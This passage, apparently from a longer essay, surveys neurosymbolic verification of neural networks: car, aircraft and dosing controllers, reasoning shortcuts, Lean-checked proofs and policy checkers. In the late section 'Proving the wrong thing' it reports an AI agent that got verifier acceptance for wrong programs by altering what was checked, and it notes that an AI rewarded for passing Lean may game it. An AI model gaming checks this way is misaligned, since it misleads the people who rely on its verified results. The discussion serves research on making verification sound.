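*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the idea with a highly simplified car. The car's position on a line is p, and it must keep p above 0, as if there were a wall at 0. At least once every T seconds, a controller chooses the car's velocity v, which takes effect at once. A safe rule is to choose only velocities for which p + Tv is greater than 0. For example, if the car is 10 metres from the wall and T is one second, it may approach the wall at any speed below 10 metres per second. It will still be short of the wall when the controller next chooses, so by induction it never reaches the wall.

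This proof shows that any controller that follows the rule is safe. To show that a network follows it, a verifier has to prove that for every p above 0, the network's choice of v keeps p + Tv above 0. That is an ordinary specification for a single run of the network, and the symbolic proof extends it to a guarantee for unlimited time.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general version of this method, called VerSAILLE. It starts with a control rule already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. VerSAILLE then derives the specification a network must meet for that proof to apply to it too. Other verifiers track the network and the physical system together, step by step, and their approximation errors build up, so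 their guarantees cover only a limited time.

Realistic control rules produce much more complicated specifications than p + Tv > 0. These specifications may include products of variables and many separate cases, while most network verifiers accept only simple linear conditions. In an aircraft application, a straightforward translation could have produced up to 39 trillion verification problems. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that reduced the number to about 19,000.

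### Aircraft that might collide

The networks in the aircraft application have 270 ReLUs each and advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another plane. They are related to the ACAS Xu networks, which give advice about turning. Teuber and colleagues checked eight cases, one for each piece of advice the pilot might already have received, and assumed that the other plane was flying level.

Two proofs, one for when the previous advice was "do not climb" and one for "do not descend", showed that the network's next advice would never lead to a collision if the planes started in a situation where the control rule could keep them safe. Each proof took about 20 minutes and covered the full range of heights, speeds and times that the networks handle. Neither proof covered the cases in which the network outputs that there is no conflict.

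The other six cases were unsafe. In one example, the network's advice switches from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at least that fast, and the planes nearly collide six seconds later. Listing all the unsafe situations took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case and produced about 5,000 to 49,000 regions of inputs. Even the two safe cases had counterexamples when the other plane was climbing or descending.

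These results are much broader than a proof of local robustness, but the networks are small. Teuber and colleagues report that related methods for proving safety over unlimited time had not scaled beyond 30 units in similar settings. A more basic obstacle to further case studies, they say, is that few existing network controllers are safe over unlimited time.

### A car on a highway

Prebet and colleagues had the same difficulty with a more realistic model of a car. They proved that a control rule prevents collisions with the car in front on a single-lane highway, for trips of any length and with varying reaction times and braking power. But the network they trained did not follow the rule. The verifier found 14,917 input regions where the network chose an unsafe action, and listing them took 3.6 hours.

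The failures also occurred when Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the car in front braked hard. The network-controlled car crashed in 996 of them, although a safe controller could have avoided a crash from every starting position. The other cars had rarely made emergency stops during training, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

They then trained a second network with many more emergency stops. They used only two layers of 16 units because the computation needed for this kind of verification grows exponentially with network size. The new network scored much better in simulations with hard braking, but the verifier still found unsafe inputs. Simulations based on those inputs produced 4,852 crashes in the standard traffic setting.

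The original simulator also differed from the written description of the car. In the description, "brake" always slowed a moving car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowered a target speed by 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore get a new target of 15 and speed up. A proof based on the written description does not apply to a car that works this way, and symbolic reasoning from that description could not reveal the mistake.

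### An antibiotic that must not build up

Sirman, Conway and colleagues had a better result with a medical example in *Vancomycert* (June 2026). They verified a small network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has five inputs: the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

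In Sirman and colleagues' simplified model of the body, the concentration from each dose rises to a peak proportional to the dose, then falls. It is therefore enough for safety that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose does not exceed the limit. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the new dose may add at most 8.

The next dose comes only after the previous one has peaked, so by then the drug level from all earlier doses is falling. The total is still within the limit, and the same condition makes the next dose safe. Sirman and colleagues proved this by induction for any number of doses in Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. Because the peak is proportional to the dose, the condition on the network is linear, and Marabou could check it for every permitted combination of the five inputs.

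The two programs work well together because Marabou can't handle an unlimited series of doses, and proving something about every unit of the network in Rocq would be very laborious. Sirman and colleagues wrote the condition once, in a language called Vehicle, which translated it for both programs. The proof by induction applies to patients who absorb and eliminate the drug at different rates, but Marabou has to check the network for the particular rates in question.

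The proof has gaps, however. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a certificate it could check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. The model treats the body as a single container. The theorem's total includes only the doses the network gives, not any drug already in the blood at the start, although the same argument should work if that amount is only falling. The proof also covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no antibiotic would pass. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate their network as a treatment.

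### What makes control easier than vision

The dosing network and the driving networks differ most importantly in what their inputs mean. Concentration is a variable in an equation about the body, so a specification can cover every concentration from zero to the limit. Nobody knows how to write a condition on 230,400 pixel values that holds exactly when an image shows a red light. Manginas and colleagues could therefore only prove results about tiny changes to particular images.

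Control networks can also be small, because their input is a few numbers that already describe the world. In an autonomous car, another network may produce those numbers from camera images. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that proofs should concentrate on the symbolic interface between the two parts. Safety requirements are about objects and distances, not pixels, and verifying large networks directly poses severe problems of scale and specification. They therefore want to specify each part's assumptions and the requirements its outputs should meet, including how uncertain those outputs are. Their paper is a research agenda and does not yet show that this works for a complete vehicle.

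The simplified car illustrates such an interface. Suppose a camera network tells the controller how far the car is from the wall, and is never wrong by more than 2 metres. If it reports 10 metres, the true distance is at least 8, so with T at one second the car may approach at any speed below 8 metres per second. The proof needs only this small change, but someone still has to establish that the network's error stays within 2 metres in any weather and on any road.

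Zheng and colleagues mention statistical methods for estimating such limits. With a statistical limit, the proof shows only that the car is safe as long as the camera network stays within that limit.

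## Do the symbols mean what the specification assumes?

A limit of 2 metres on a camera network's error has a clear meaning, because people can measure how far a car is from a wall. Many safety rules use words that are harder to define. For the rule "stop at a stop sign", nobody has a formula for exactly those arrays of pixel values that show a stop sign, at any size and angle, in any light, perhaps half hidden by a branch. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) points out that anyone who had such a formula could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

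### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues use a second network in place of the missing formula. Suppose a network f turns camera images into driving commands. An engineer trains another network, g, solely to detect stop signs, then specifies that for every image x, if g(x) is "yes", f(x) must be "decelerate". Because this is a simple condition on the outputs of two networks with the same input, existing verifiers need only small changes to check it. Xie and colleagues extended one such verifier, Marabou, to do so.

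Xie and colleagues tried the method on small networks that classify handwritten digits or German traffic signs, with the sign images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. For each of ten kinds of sign, they trained a detector for that sign and a classifier for all signs. They then used a verifier to try to prove that the classifier names the right sign whenever the detector responds. The verifier succeeded for every traffic-sign classifier. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every problem except one, on which it ran out of time. They suspect that the low resolution of the sign images made the difference. But the property also holds for any classifier if the detector never responds, so the value of such a proof depends on how good the detector is.

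The proof covers the images that g classifies as stop signs, which may differ from the images that actually show them. If g misses signs covered in snow, f can accelerate past a snowy sign and still meet the specification. If g classifies a red balloon as a sign, f has to brake for the balloon. A network that brakes exactly when g detects a sign meets the specification, however inaccurate g is. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. This makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

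Proving that g is correct would require the definition of a stop sign that g was meant to replace, so engineers have to test g on images that people have labelled. If g recognises the sign in all of 300 random images of stop signs, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such images. Given the proof, f also fails to brake for fewer than about 1%. Testing f directly on the same 300 images could have given the same bound, but the proof saves work later. Engineers can test g thoroughly once, then rerun the verifier after each retraining of f instead of collecting new labelled images.

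A specification network can also restrict a proof to realistic inputs. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Autoencoders usually do this badly when the input is unlike their training data. When a property of digit classifiers was limited to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples looked like digits, whereas without the limit the counterexamples were often random noise. This matters because, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a specification should cover only the inputs a network will meet in use, but usually nobody can define that set precisely. The most common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

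### From metres to vectors

Even when the inputs are measurements, a network rarely receives them in their original units, because programmers first convert them into numbers that suit training. The requirement is therefore stated in metres or milligrams, while the verifier checks properties of unitless vectors. Verification researchers call the difficulty of connecting the two the embedding gap. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input with two possible values, "yes" and "no", which the network receives as 0 and 1. Verifiers usually let such an input take any value between 0 and 1, so they may report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

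Vehicle, the language that Sirman and colleagues used for their dosing network, is meant to close this gap. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, divide a proof about a system that contains a network into three claims:

1. The system is safe with any controller that meets a certain condition in real-world units.
2. Any network that meets a certain condition on vectors also meets the real-world condition, once the conversions before and after it are included.
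3. This particular network meets the condition on vectors.

People can prove the first claim in a proof assistant, and a verifier can prove the third. Vehicle links the two by deriving the condition on vectors from the real-world condition and the conversions.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current and previous readings, measured from the centre of the road, and chooses a change in the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, a program that checks formal proofs, that the car never leaves the road if the controller meets this condition whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre:

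−1.25 < output + 2 × current − previous < 1.25

If the car kept moving as it did in the last step, its next position would be twice the current reading minus the previous one. The controller has to bring that point to within 1.25 metres of the centre. Sensor errors can shift the point by up to 0.75 metres, and a change in the wind can add 1 metre. These distances total 3 metres, exactly half the width of the road.

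The network itself receives each reading rescaled from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so a reading of 1 metre becomes (1 + 4)/8 = 0.625. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled readings and y is the output, the condition becomes

2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

for all x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. This is the same requirement, but a road engineer would have trouble recognising it or spotting a mistake in it. Vehicle derives it automatically, passes it to Marabou and exports the result to Agda. Agda has to trust that result, as Rocq did in the dosing proof, although it does check that the network file hasn't changed since.

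The proof also depends on the car's software using the same conversion. Suppose the software rescaled readings from the range −5 to 5 instead. The network would then receive a reading of 1 metre as 0.6, which stands for 0.8 metres in the proof. Marabou's result would still be true of the network, but the car could leave the road.

Vehicle can connect metres to vectors because someone can write the conversion as a formula, but no such formula connects a street scene to the pixel values in a photograph of it. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not easy to apply to vision or language, where nobody has clear criteria for a correct answer.

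### Right answers from wrong symbols

Engineers often train a neurosymbolic system only on its final answers, because labelling every symbol, such as "pedestrian" or "7", in every image is expensive. They rely on the rules to give the symbols their intended meanings, but the rules may allow other meanings.

For example, a system might receive two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The same network reads each image separately, and a rule gives the answer "same" if the two readings are equal and "different" if they are not. Suppose the network learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

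| Digits in the images | Network's readings | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Same |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Different |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Different |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Same |

The system gives the right answer in every case even though the network misreads every digit. More training data would not help, because the table already contains every possible case. A proof that the system always answers correctly would be sound. But if an engineer reused the network in a system that adds the digits, that system would give 2 as the sum of 0 and 0.

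This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. In the simplest case, let g be the true values of the symbols in an input, α(g) the values the network outputs, and β the rules that turn values into an answer. The network has learned a shortcut if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) differs from g for at least one possible g. In the second row of the table, g is (0, 1), α(g) is (1, 0), and β gives "different" for both.

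This definition lets us count shortcuts. A network that reads both images together can map each of the four pairs to either of the two pairs with the same answer. That gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to get every answer right, and 15 of them are shortcuts. A network that reads each image separately has only four options: read both digits correctly, swap them, always read 0, or always read 1. The last two make every pair look the same, so training rules them out and the swap is the only shortcut left.

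The driving rules in Manginas and colleagues' example have a similar ambiguity. Their formula multiplies (1 − car) by (1 − red light), so it gives the same result if a network reports every car as a red light and every red light as a car. A certificate of robustness would be just as valid for that network. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe how such a mix-up could become dangerous. A network that must stop a car for pedestrians and red lights can learn to report pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for a pedestrian.

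The same mix-up could mislead a verifier. Suppose someone uses the learned "pedestrian" symbol in a proof that a car always stops for pedestrians, much as Xie and colleagues use a detector. If the symbol never appears when a pedestrian does, the proof can succeed without covering any case with a pedestrian.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not help answer this question, because they assumed, as their opponents did, that mental representations have contents, and argued about how those representations are built. A classical machine can be fully systematic even if its symbol JOHN stands for Mary and its symbol MARY stands for John. It can still represent both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. Its operations apply to both representations, and run the same way whichever person each symbol stands for, because they depend only on form. What connects a symbol to the thing it represents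 is a separate question, which cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues treat reasoning shortcuts as failures to solve this problem.

### When the rules do fix the meanings

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. The right combination can exclude them, as in digit addition. Suppose the same network classifies each image separately, and the training data give the sum for every pair of digits. Two images of a 7 must add up to 14, so the network has to classify a 7 as 7. The same argument works for every other digit.

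Experiments by Marconato and colleagues in 2023 support this. They tested three kinds of neurosymbolic system on addition and counted only those whose answers were almost perfect. Between 83% and 100% of these systems had learned a shortcut when the architecture did not keep the two digits separate, compared with none when it did.

Gaps in the training data can bring the shortcuts back. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained the systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The systems' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false detections, were 85 to 99 out of 100 for the sums but less than 1 for the digits. Labelling some of the digits helped two of the three kinds of system recover the right meanings, but only when combined with a change to the training objective.

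One system scored 71 for its decisions and 39 for its symbols on real driving scenes described by 21 symbols. When it was also trained on labelled symbols, its symbol score rose to about 60 but its decision score fell to 68. Choosing between the two versions by decision score alone would therefore favour the one with the lower symbol score.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a theorem about when training must produce the right meanings. The theorem assumes that each image determines its true symbols and that these determine the answer. It also assumes that a system undecided between two readings with different answers is less sure of any answer than it would be with one definite reading. If a count like the one above then finds no shortcuts, any system that fits the training distribution perfectly has learned the intended meanings for inputs from that distribution. An engineer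 can use the theorem to design a better training task but still has to check the trained network, because real networks seldom fit perfectly.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, wrote a program that checks whether a set of rules leaves only one possible assignment of meanings. In one of their examples, a network has four outputs, which should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The rules require only that the first and fourth add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments that use each number once satisfy these rules. Two remain once we know that the first output means 0, and only the intended one remains once we also know that the second means 1.

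Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so it can be very hard in the worst case, but the program took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks. It found one shortcut (the swap in the table above) for comparing binary digits and at least 10,000 for each of two driving tasks. Takemura and colleagues represented each driving task by only a few artificial examples, so the full training data might exclude many of these shortcuts. For one of the driving tasks, their repair program removed the shortcuts only after it had specified the meanings of all 21 outputs, which left none for the rules to determine.

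Other researchers change how the network connects to the rules. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) matched each network output to exactly one logical symbol. On variants of a handwritten-digit task, their method led to significantly fewer shortcuts than earlier methods that used probability distributions.

A system without shortcuts can still misread images. Even if the rules and labels establish that the symbol "7" stands for sevens, the network may read an untidy 7 as a 1. Ruling out shortcuts establishes what a symbol means, but engineers must still find out how often the network applies it correctly.

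### What explicit symbols are good for

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping the symbols explicit. Engineers can state a requirement in terms of symbols and add a component that blocks any action that violates it. Users can trace a decision back to its symbols and correct any that are wrong. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, a recorded pedestrian probability of 0.1 points to a fault in perception, while 0.9 points to the rules or the brakes. A single network that turns pixels directly into braking commands produces no such record.

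Marra and colleagues also note that a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification expresses it correctly and the symbols mean what the specification assumes. They describe a system that is given images of three digits and trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. A network that classifies every image as 0 always satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0. An explanation based on the symbols accurately describes how the rules led to a decision, but not how the network produced the symbols. For example, if a car's network had learned to classify pedestrians as red lights, the car would stop for a pedestrian, and the explanation would cite a red light.

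For camera images, neurosymbolic designs largely move the unverified step into perception. A network without explicit symbols has the same problem, because any guarantee about pedestrians requires some connection between pixels and pedestrians. Explicit symbols at least let people test that connection separately, by labelling a sample of images and comparing the labels with the symbols the network produces. Marconato and colleagues used this kind of test to discover that their driving system relied on poor symbols to make its better decisions.

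Such a test has the limits of any sampling. Even if a proof about the rules is exact, a claim about real pedestrians that relies on it is no more certain than the evidence that the network detects them. This is less of a problem when the symbols are measurements. The proof for the car in the crosswind already allows for a sensor error of 0.25 metres, and an engineer can check a position sensor against a tape measure.

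## Can a symbolic checker guarantee outputs when the network is unverified?

For some tasks, an engineer needs no evidence about the network, because a separate program can check each answer. Suppose a network has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. If it proposes 89 and 97, one multiplication shows that the answer is right, regardless of how the network found it. In a propose-and-check design, a small symbolic program accepts or rejects each answer the network proposes, and only accepted answers reach the user.

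If the checker is sound, every accepted answer meets the specification. This holds for every setting of the network's weights, so retraining can't undo it. The network could have the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, for example by factoring 8,633 but never 8,051. The user would then get correct factors for 8,633 and no answer for 8,051. Systematicity affects how often the network succeeds, but not whether an accepted answer is correct.

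The design is useful only when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It would be pointless for the toy language of 20 names and 10 verbs, because a program that can check who acts on whom can also work that out by itself.

Rejecting an answer also has to be safe. A car can't leave its speed undecided, so its checker needs a safe action to use instead. For the simplified car approaching a wall, the checker could reject any speed at which the car would reach the wall before the next decision, and stop the car instead. The car would then be safe even if the network always proposed full speed.

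A sound checker makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If a network finds a proof in one out of ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed. But attempts by the same network are rarely independent, and if the network can't solve this kind of problem, more attempts won't help.

Repeated attempts are dangerous when the checker is another neural network. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) points out that soundness is then probabilistic. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and a network submits 100 different wrong answers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, again assuming independence.

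### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics suits this design because checking a proof can take seconds even when finding it took years. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released, a few hours apart, Lean-checked proofs that two classes of computation, VP and VNP, are different. The proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, and the question was whether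 the permanent has a comparable one.

It does not, at least for methods that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's result that, for an n-by-n table, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but enough for the same conclusion.

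Few people could check such proofs by hand. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), puts Anthropic's proof at 70 pages of text and 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's at about 440,000 lines. Readers don't have to trust the models that wrote the proofs, because the kernel checks every line.

The same is true of October's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. Some of those tokens may have gone into dead ends, but that doesn't affect whether the final proof is valid.

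OpenAI's larger release of mathematics that month shows the difference between how often an AI solves problems and whether the proofs it produces are correct. The release contained 722 manuscripts, but Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Three papers were later retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

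### What Lean does not check

Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose the Lean definition of a circuit had accidentally left out multiplication. Circuits that only add can't compute even ad + bc, the permanent of a 2×2 matrix, so it would be easy to prove that they can't compute the permanent in general. Lean would accept this proof, but the proof wouldn't answer Valiant's question, which mathematicians had been asking since the 1970s.

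Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which are far shorter than the proof. Stefan Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the main theorem in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so the result won't make verifiers faster.

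The Xena post recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by an AI. In mid-November, it noted that nobody had yet applied these tests systematically to OpenAI's release. One reason for caution is that an AI rewarded for getting code past Lean may find a way to do so without proving the intended theorem.

OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, both as ordinary mathematical text and in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the two proofs don't correspond, so the Lean version doesn't validate the text. It also proves that no algorithm can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. A mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument, but if the formal theorem correctly expresses the intended claim, a valid Lean proof establishes it even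 if the text is wrong.

Formal proofs must also include steps that people take for granted. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short calculation that combines strings of bits using only elementary operations. Any expert can see that a computer can do it in polynomial time, and Fortnow didn't mention this when explaining the proof in a 2025 post. But proving it in Lean for a Turing machine is very complicated.

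The kernel is itself a program, and in August 2026 Lean's developers published two accounts of bugs that affected its soundness. Lean's creator writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents are very good at finding such weaknesses. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several independent programs. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction.

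The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so the developers also wrote a version in another programming language. They could take these steps because a proof checker is small and has a precise specification, but nobody can do the same for the language models that write the proofs.

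### A network as a proof about a chip

The network in the mathematical examples produces a proof, but in a neural certificate it is part of the proof. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) uses such certificates to verify computer chip designs. A chip may run for billions of clock ticks, and engineers want to know that nothing bad ever happens (safety) and that something good eventually does (liveness).

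Their example is a circuit that counts from 0 to 63, one number per tick, and then starts again. One signal, a, is on while the count is below 60. Another, b, is on when the count is exactly 60. The specification requires a to stay on until b comes on, and b to come on eventually. A proof needs two things:

- An invariant is a set of states that includes the starting state and that no tick can leave. Here, the set says that as long as the circuit is still waiting for b, the count is between 0 and 60. This rules out the failure in which both signals are off before b has come on.
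- A ranking function gives each state a number that must fall at every tick while the circuit is waiting, but can't fall forever. Here, the number is 61 minus the count. It falls from 61 to 1, so the wait must end.

The invariant and the rank are obvious for a counter but can be very hard to find for a real design. Giacobbe and colleagues train a small network to represent both. The network takes the values stored in the circuit as input and outputs one number for each state. This number serves as the rank, and states where it is at or below a learned threshold belong to the invariant.

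A solver then searches every possible state for a counterexample, such as a tick that leads out of the invariant or fails to lower the rank when it should. If the solver finds one, the network trains on it and tries again. If none exists, the design meets its specification for runs of any length. This follows by the same kind of induction as in the proof about antibiotic doses, so the solver only has to consider one tick at a time.

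The network doesn't need to be systematic for this method to work. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method for liveness, notes that a large enough network could in theory be a lookup table for all the states. Such a network would be like the phrase-book learner, but the solver would still accept it if every entry was right. In practice the table would be far too large for anything but toy designs, so the method depends on finding a compact pattern.

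The solver does verify a network here, but a very small one that its designers chose partly because it is easy to check. The finished chip doesn't contain the network.

In the 2025 experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues compared their method with three established symbolic programs on 634 tasks, allowing five hours per task. The table shows how many tasks each method completed.

| Property | Tasks | Neural certificates | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
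|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both together | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |
| Total | 634 | 554 | 540 | 435 | 380 |

Neural certificates have a small overall lead over nuXmv, and the symbolic programs were better at pure safety. The larger advantage is speed. On tasks that combined safety and liveness, neural certificates were faster than the best of the other programs on 61% of tasks, at least 100 times faster on 43%, and at least 100,000 times faster on 6%. In the 2024 experiments on 194 liveness tasks, the earlier version completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial program in the same time.

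The method's success was uneven. On one of the eleven designs, it completed only 3 of 20 combined tasks, while rIC3 and ABC completed all 20. Most failures occurred in training, where the program that chooses the network's weights sometimes hit memory faults or numerical errors. Using Z3 instead raised the completion rate from 87% to 96% but slowed training. Because a separate solver checks the result, such errors can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one.

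The designs are all textbook-level, and Giacobbe and colleagues wrote many of the specifications themselves. Their method also can't yet handle procedure calls or data structures that grow while a program runs, which rules out most software.

### Policies written in ordinary language

A company might want the same assurance for a chatbot that answers questions about its returns policy. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a method by Bayless and colleagues in which a language model translates a written policy into logical rules that a solver can use. Each rule also has a version in ordinary language so people can review it. Amazon offers this approach to customers as Automated Reasoning checks.

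Suppose the policy is "Customers may return an item within 30 days if it is unopened or faulty". The translation might allow a return exactly when the purchase was at most 30 days ago and the item is either unopened or faulty. The chatbot tells a customer, "You can return the laptop, because you bought it 20 days ago and haven't opened it." A language model translates this answer into two facts and a conclusion. The solver then looks for a case in which the rules and the facts are true but the conclusion is false. There is none, so the answer follows from the policy.

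The solver is as reliable as Lean, but the whole check is weaker because a language model has to translate every new answer, usually with nobody reading the result, and a sound solver can't detect a bad translation. With Lean, a mathematician can read the statement of a theorem once and then rely on it. The check also takes the facts as given. It can't establish whether the laptop is really faulty, and using a photograph as evidence would raise all the problems of perception.

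The errors measured in a similar system came from the language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tests NSVIF, which turns a user's instruction into constraints and checks whether a model's output satisfies them. NSVIF wrongly accepted 23 outputs and wrongly rejected 18. The methods it was compared with did much worse, and each made one of these two kinds of error at a rate of around 10%.

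All 23 wrong acceptances occurred because GPT-4.1, the language model in the system, changed the output while passing it to a checker. An ordinary program could have copied the text exactly. Of the 18 wrong rejections, 12 occurred because GPT-4.1 misjudged a constraint about meaning, such as one on tone or content, that no simple program could test. The other six came from failures to write a working checker, an invented constraint and another copying error.

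Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. The returns policy could also mean that customers may return unopened items within 30 days and faulty items at any time. The two readings give the same answer for the laptop but different answers for a faulty kettle bought 45 days ago. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) proposes a way to find such ambiguities. Its system, VERIMED, uses a solver to test whether different translations of the same requirement are equivalent. If they aren't, the solver produces a case like the kettle, which helps a person decide what the requirement should say.

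VERIMED also checks for contradictions, which are worse than ambiguities because anything follows from them. If one rule forbids the return of sale items and another always allows the return of faulty ones, no case of a faulty sale item satisfies both. A solver that searches for a counterexample to an answer about such an item will never find one, so it will accept any answer, including both "You can return it" and "You can't return it".

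### Proving the wrong thing

To get past a sound checker, an AI system may change the statement being checked instead of improving the answer. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), an AI agent had to translate a program and its specification into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and repair the result until the verifier accepted it. The agent obtained proofs for 98% of the correct programs and also for 98% of the programs known to be wrong.

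If Dafny's verifier is sound, whatever it proved in those cases was true. The agent must have changed the program or the specification, so the proof no longer applied to the original. An accepted proof in this set-up was therefore no evidence that the original program was correct. The agent lacked the safeguards of the paper's own method, which include separate stages and a point after which the agent can't change its earlier work.

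The opposite failure occurred when an agent only added annotations to the original programs and left the rest to a traditional verifier. Although 98% of the programs reached the verifier, it proved only 2%. The paper attributes this partly to missing formal descriptions of what the programs could assume about their inputs and surroundings, which people usually leave unstated and a verifier can't supply.

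Asking people to read the formal statement helps only if they can understand it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied access control policies, the formal rules that determine who can use which data in a cloud service. Administrators often can't tell what these rules permit. On the hardest task in a user study, reviewing a change to a policy, people were right 39% of the time. With a tool that summarised the permitted requests in readable form and checked each summary's accuracy, they were right 93% of the time.

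### What happens outside the check

A check on one output covers only that output. Suppose an AI agent writes a Lean proof, emails it to a colleague and deletes some files. Lean can verify the proof, but it can't verify that the email was honest or that the files were unimportant. For the same reason, Lean's new command for rechecking a proof runs in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.

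Acceptable actions can also add up to an unacceptable result. If a checker allows payments of up to $1,000, an agent can make 50 payments of $900 and spend $45,000. A better specification would limit the total, as the dosing network's specification does by counting earlier doses. But someone has to think of that limit in advance. When the harm depends on how the world responds, a proof also needs a model of that response. The dosing proof relies on equations for how the body absorbs and eliminates one drug. Nobody has comparable equations for what happens when a general assistant advises millions of people over several years.

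Some of the most important properties of a general assistant, such as honesty, have no accepted formal statement. A checker for the returns policy can reject a false claim, but suppose a customer is entitled to a refund or a voucher, and the chatbot mentions only the voucher. Everything it says follows from the policy, so the checker would accept the answer, yet the customer may well feel misled. Requiring the chatbot to list every option would fix this case, but it would also make answers long and full of things the customer doesn't need.

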